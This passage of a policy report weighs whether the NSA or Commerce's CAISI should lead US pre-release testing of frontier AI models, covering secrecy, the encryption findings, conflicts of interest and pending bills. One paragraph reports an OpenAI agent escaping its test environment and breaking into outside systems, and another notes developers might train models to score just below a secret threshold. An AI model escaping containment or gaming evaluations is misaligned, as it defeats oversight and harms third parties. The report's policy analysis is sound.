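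The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Around the start of November, Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore has only the order's instructions for the framework. The government may have good reason to keep the benchmark questions and the threshold secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reasoning seems less applicable to the rules on who takes part and how long a review lasts.

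One of those rules did become public. According to Defense One, the White House told major developers in August that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The program therefore leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most. Including them would have done little about Chinese developers, who have no obvious reason to give the NSA their unreleased models. Nextgov noted in July that Chinese open models were starting to match the hacking abilities of leading American ones.

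Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." The remark is one of the clearest public signs of the agency's ambitions, but "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system or testing how it performs against classified networks. Kosiba did not name any companies or say whether one had given the NSA an unreleased model. His remark is at least as consistent with wanting tools for the agency's own work as with wanting to check models for danger, and it does not show that the voluntary program was running.

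### White House control and Clayton's task force

In the autumn the White House sought more control over Commerce's testers. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Information cited an unnamed White House official, as well as an unnamed Commerce official who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, the White House's involvement began before the executive order.

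The Associated Press reported in November that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), with a headline that also cites unnamed sources. The two reports broadly agree, though they may share some sources.

In October, Trump also chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force." Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei (2026) infers in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of December 6, that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly played a role" in the choice. The appointment alone gives the NSA no new power over model releases.

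### The encryption findings

The NSA's next contact with the companies concerned code-breaking, its oldest specialty. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier the NSA had publicly urged a faster move to those standards, and it also issued specific guidelines for companies. The White House circulated the joint statement with one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential."

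All of that is on the record. The account of what happened beforehand comes from VandeHei, who attributes none of it to a named official or company employee. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

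A request to pause research goes further than anything in section 3, which deals with finished or nearly finished models and their release. It also shows why the NSA would want to learn of companies' findings well before a 30-day review. A discovery that worries the agency may be months old by the time a company has a model ready for trusted partners.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA "scrutinizes — and occasionally slows — unreleased models" more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't give a source for the claim, name the models, or describe how the NSA slowed them. The two June cases might be among those he meant, but in the published accounts Commerce and White House officials handled both.

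The claim appears to contradict the White House's position in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies." Both could be true in a narrow sense, because an agency can ask a company to wait without having licensing power, and a company that agrees has still made its own decision. But after what happened to Fable 5, a developer might not feel free to refuse.

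## Whether defense and intelligence agencies or Commerce should lead

Officials were fighting over who should lead the testing before Trump signed the June order. In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models, and Commerce officials resisted it. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight." The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third faction of pro-industry aides.

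The people who want the NSA in charge have mostly spoken anonymously. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made one of the stronger public statements on the agency's behalf. He said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But Himes was asking for access, and he also wanted Commerce to have a role. Like his, most arguments for the NSA are good reasons to give the agency a part in the testing, but they don't show that it should lead.

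### What the NSA would bring

The NSA's main advantage is its knowledge of cyberattacks. Its staff break into foreign networks and watch foreign hackers try to break into American ones, so they can tell whether an attack written by a model is new or only looks impressive.

That knowledge can be shared, at least in principle. The 2024 memorandum directed the NSA to build the classified hacking tests and put Commerce in charge of the unclassified tests and of dealing with the companies. CAISI's May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Under both arrangements, the NSA could contribute its classified knowledge and secure facilities without being in charge.

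In practice, sharing may be slow and awkward. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) reported that some officials favored routing the testing through the NSA. Others told CNN that only CAISI was properly staffed for the work and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it. One likely complication is that a company's engineers need to know how their model failed in order to fix it, and many have no security clearance. The NSA can avoid this problem for a few people. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an arrangement between the agency and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models.

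Some tests need classified knowledge from the start. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The tester has to know that information to recognize it in the model's answer. Adler still wanted CAISI involved and called it "essential for this testing." CAISI would then need to add cleared staff or borrow them.

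Supporters of the NSA can also argue that it would act on a finding at once. It could warn defense contractors or help fix a vulnerability in a military network without waiting for another agency's report. But the June order gives the NSA no power to keep a dangerous model off the market. When the government forced a company to withdraw its models in June, it used Commerce's export controls.

The NSA's skill in code-breaking mattered in the encryption case because few outsiders could have judged how serious the companies' results were. But according to VandeHei, the companies had been briefing CAISI as well as the NSA.

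The argument for NSA leadership is strongest on the hacking threshold, because whoever decides which models pass a secret test must be able to read and understand the evidence. But an official elsewhere in the government could do this with a clearance and good technical advisers, some of them from the NSA.

Another argument concerns enforcement. Biden's testing went through NIST and was voluntary. Trump's approach "brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract," writes Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays with Horowitz. A supplier that breaks a contract can lose it, while a company faces no direct penalty for ignoring a voluntary tester. But this only works on companies that want government business, and tests written into a purchase contract don't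 cover dangers to the public.

### What Commerce would bring

According to Gold, much of the AI industry thinks CAISI should be the government's main contact because of its expertise and existing agreements. In early 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued that the new administration should continue the scientific work of CAISI's predecessor, including its assessments of national security risks.

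Commerce can publish its methods, so other researchers can repeat its tests and find mistakes in them. The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that the public will not get to comment on the NSA's criteria and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. An agency has good reason to hide its test questions, because developers might train their models to the test, but that is a weaker reason to hide how it scores the answers. Commerce's advantage has been mostly theoretical, however, since the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its reviews in June.

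The companies' willingness to work with CAISI is harder to interpret. Five leading developers have signed agreements with it. They may well trust its staff, but they may also like that it can't make them do anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Because the testing is voluntary, a company could stop sharing its models if CAISI became inconvenient.

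Foreign companies would probably prefer Commerce too. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country. Commerce's CAISI also has a memorandum of understanding with Britain's AI Security Institute to share research and model testing.

The British institute does have ties to the intelligence world, however. In September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Britain seems to have found a way to use intelligence expertise in a civilian institute. The institute also has more public results than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

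Commerce also has the broader mandate. The NSA's threshold covers only hacking ability, while CAISI also covers biological and chemical weapons. Commerce's role in testing for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes, is less settled. Biden told Commerce to test whether models would carry out malicious behavior on their own, but CAISI now focuses more on hacking and weapons.

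In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A hacking benchmark can measure whether a model is able to do this, but finding out whether it would do so without being asked requires a different kind of test.

### CAISI's size and exposure to politics

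CAISI is very small for such a broad job. It has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, by Gold's figures. Transformer puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million, made up of a regular appropriation of $10 million and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money.

No comparable figures are public for the NSA's AI Security Center because the agency's budget is classified. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but its size does not show how many of its people could test a frontier model. The officials who told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff evidently thought few NSA employees could do this work.

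CAISI has also been politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's leader, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In May it had CAISI delete the announcement of three new testing agreements, saying the announcement conflicted with the coming executive order. CNN's sources said the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

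These are serious objections to relying on CAISI as it stands, but the NSA would probably be no safer from political pressure. Trump fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. The NSA also does most of its work in secret, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if someone pressured its testers. Writing CAISI's duties into law would protect them better than moving them to another agency that answers to the same president.

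### Conflicts of interest

The NSA spies partly by exploiting unpatched software flaws, so it wants models that can find them. Its director also decides whether such a model is dangerous enough for special review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review window gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive as well as defensive uses.

Suppose the NSA gets a covered model 30 days before any power company does, and the model finds a serious flaw in a common operating system. If the agency tells the developer, the flaw can be fixed, but the NSA loses a way into foreign computers. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw until someone else finds it, perhaps soon after the trusted partners get the same model. Power companies would be exposed in the meantime.

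This could bias the NSA's judgment of a model in either direction. It might set a low threshold so that more models come to it early, or press for a slow release to keep a good tool from foreign rivals. It might also judge a company more leniently if the company gives it generous access. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of these things.

The NSA's defenders can fairly reply that the agency also protects military networks, which run much of the same commercial software, so an unfixed flaw endangers those networks too. They can also argue that people who exploit flaws for a living are unusually good at judging how much a model would help an attacker.

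Two safeguards already exist on paper. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, several agencies including Commerce decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. But those rules deal with individual flaws, and a capable model might find thousands. The June order, as quoted by Ropes & Gray, also makes early access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements." A developer could insist that the NSA use its model only for testing during the review, not in operations. Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell whether any developer has obtained such a promise.

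The Defense Department has another conflict of interest, because it buys models and can punish the companies that make them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that the punishment can go well beyond a lost contract. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to give the NSA an unreleased model, since a report on the model's weaknesses could become evidence against the company.

Himes had a similar worry, saying that if Hegseth went after Anthropic out of wounded pride, it would be "a massive liability for United States national security." The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that NSPM-11 dropped Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses without replacing it. Without that framework, a company's own terms of use become a more important limit on how the government uses its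 models, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic over such terms.

The Pentagon now also helps collect reports of problems with models. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton leads. He is to build the system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that reports a problem candidly will be disclosing it to a senior official of one of its largest potential customers.

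Commerce isn't neutral either. Its export controls took two Anthropic models off the market, and its mission is to promote economic growth, which could make it too lenient. Transformer reported that, partly for that reason, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI, which tests models, to the Energy, State or Defense departments. But CAISI is separate from the officials who impose export controls, and it had only a peripheral part in the June decision. This separation kept the testers out of the punishment, but it also seems to have left their evidence with little influence on the decision.

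Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the companion essay to Nguyen's, doubts that internal accountability will work unless the people enforcing it respect outside checks. He wants Congress to watch the issue closely in its annual defense bill. Nguyen wants Congress to put the memorandum's assurance rules into law and pay for independent evaluation.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

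Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to Executive Order 14409 that would leave the final decisions with the national security agencies. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. That objection relies on a broad reading of the order. It is weaker on Senator Budd's reading, in which the agencies set the threshold together.

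Liu first proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Contractors such as universities and nonprofits run these centers for the government. A center would assess the model, and agencies with the necessary clearances would then make the decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in much this way, through a program called FedRAMP.

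The centers have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that an extra step would take time and money, which could be a problem in a review that lasts at most 30 days.

Their independence from the NSA is more doubtful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, such a center must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The four that Liu names are parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and all work under Defense Department contracts. The NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centers could catch technical errors but might be slow to tell their main customer that its threshold was wrong.

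An earlier Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would avoid part of this problem by making Commerce the sponsor of the new research center.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so a water utility, for example, could see whether it qualified. Ropes & Gray points out that early access could give some companies a competitive advantage, which makes an unexplained choice of partners hard to defend. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the hacking benchmarks. This proposal seems easier to adopt and harder to argue against than the other, though it would not check the NSA's judgment of the models themselves.

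### Bills for a regulator in Commerce

Three bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by December 4, 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
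| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and a Commerce secretary able to block a release | Discussion draft |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill to let states keep stronger laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

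The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties, because Maloy, a Utah Republican, backs it. It is also the strictest. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of their development. The Commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises companies due process, which Anthropic says the Pentagon did not give it.

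Hashim and colleagues mention no role for the NSA or the Pentagon in any of the three bills, and neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act. A regulator in Commerce would still need classified knowledge to test for the worst attacks. Unless Congress required the NSA to help, Commerce would have to ask for its help, and Trump has dropped the rule that made agencies share their test results with Commerce. If a law didn't address the NSA director's role under the June order, developers could also face two reviews of the same model.

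Funding may matter as much as the wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a required evaluation is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with new models. The paper counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That supports the SAFE AI Act's approach. But CAISI's present staff would come to about six people per company, even if everyone, including managers, worked only on testing.

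A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, Transformer reported in July. That is less than a quarter of the British institute's funding. An earlier draft of a broader AI bill would have authorized $100 million.

Any bill that fails to pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Outside audits could therefore start under an intelligence official before Congress votes on giving the job to Commerce.
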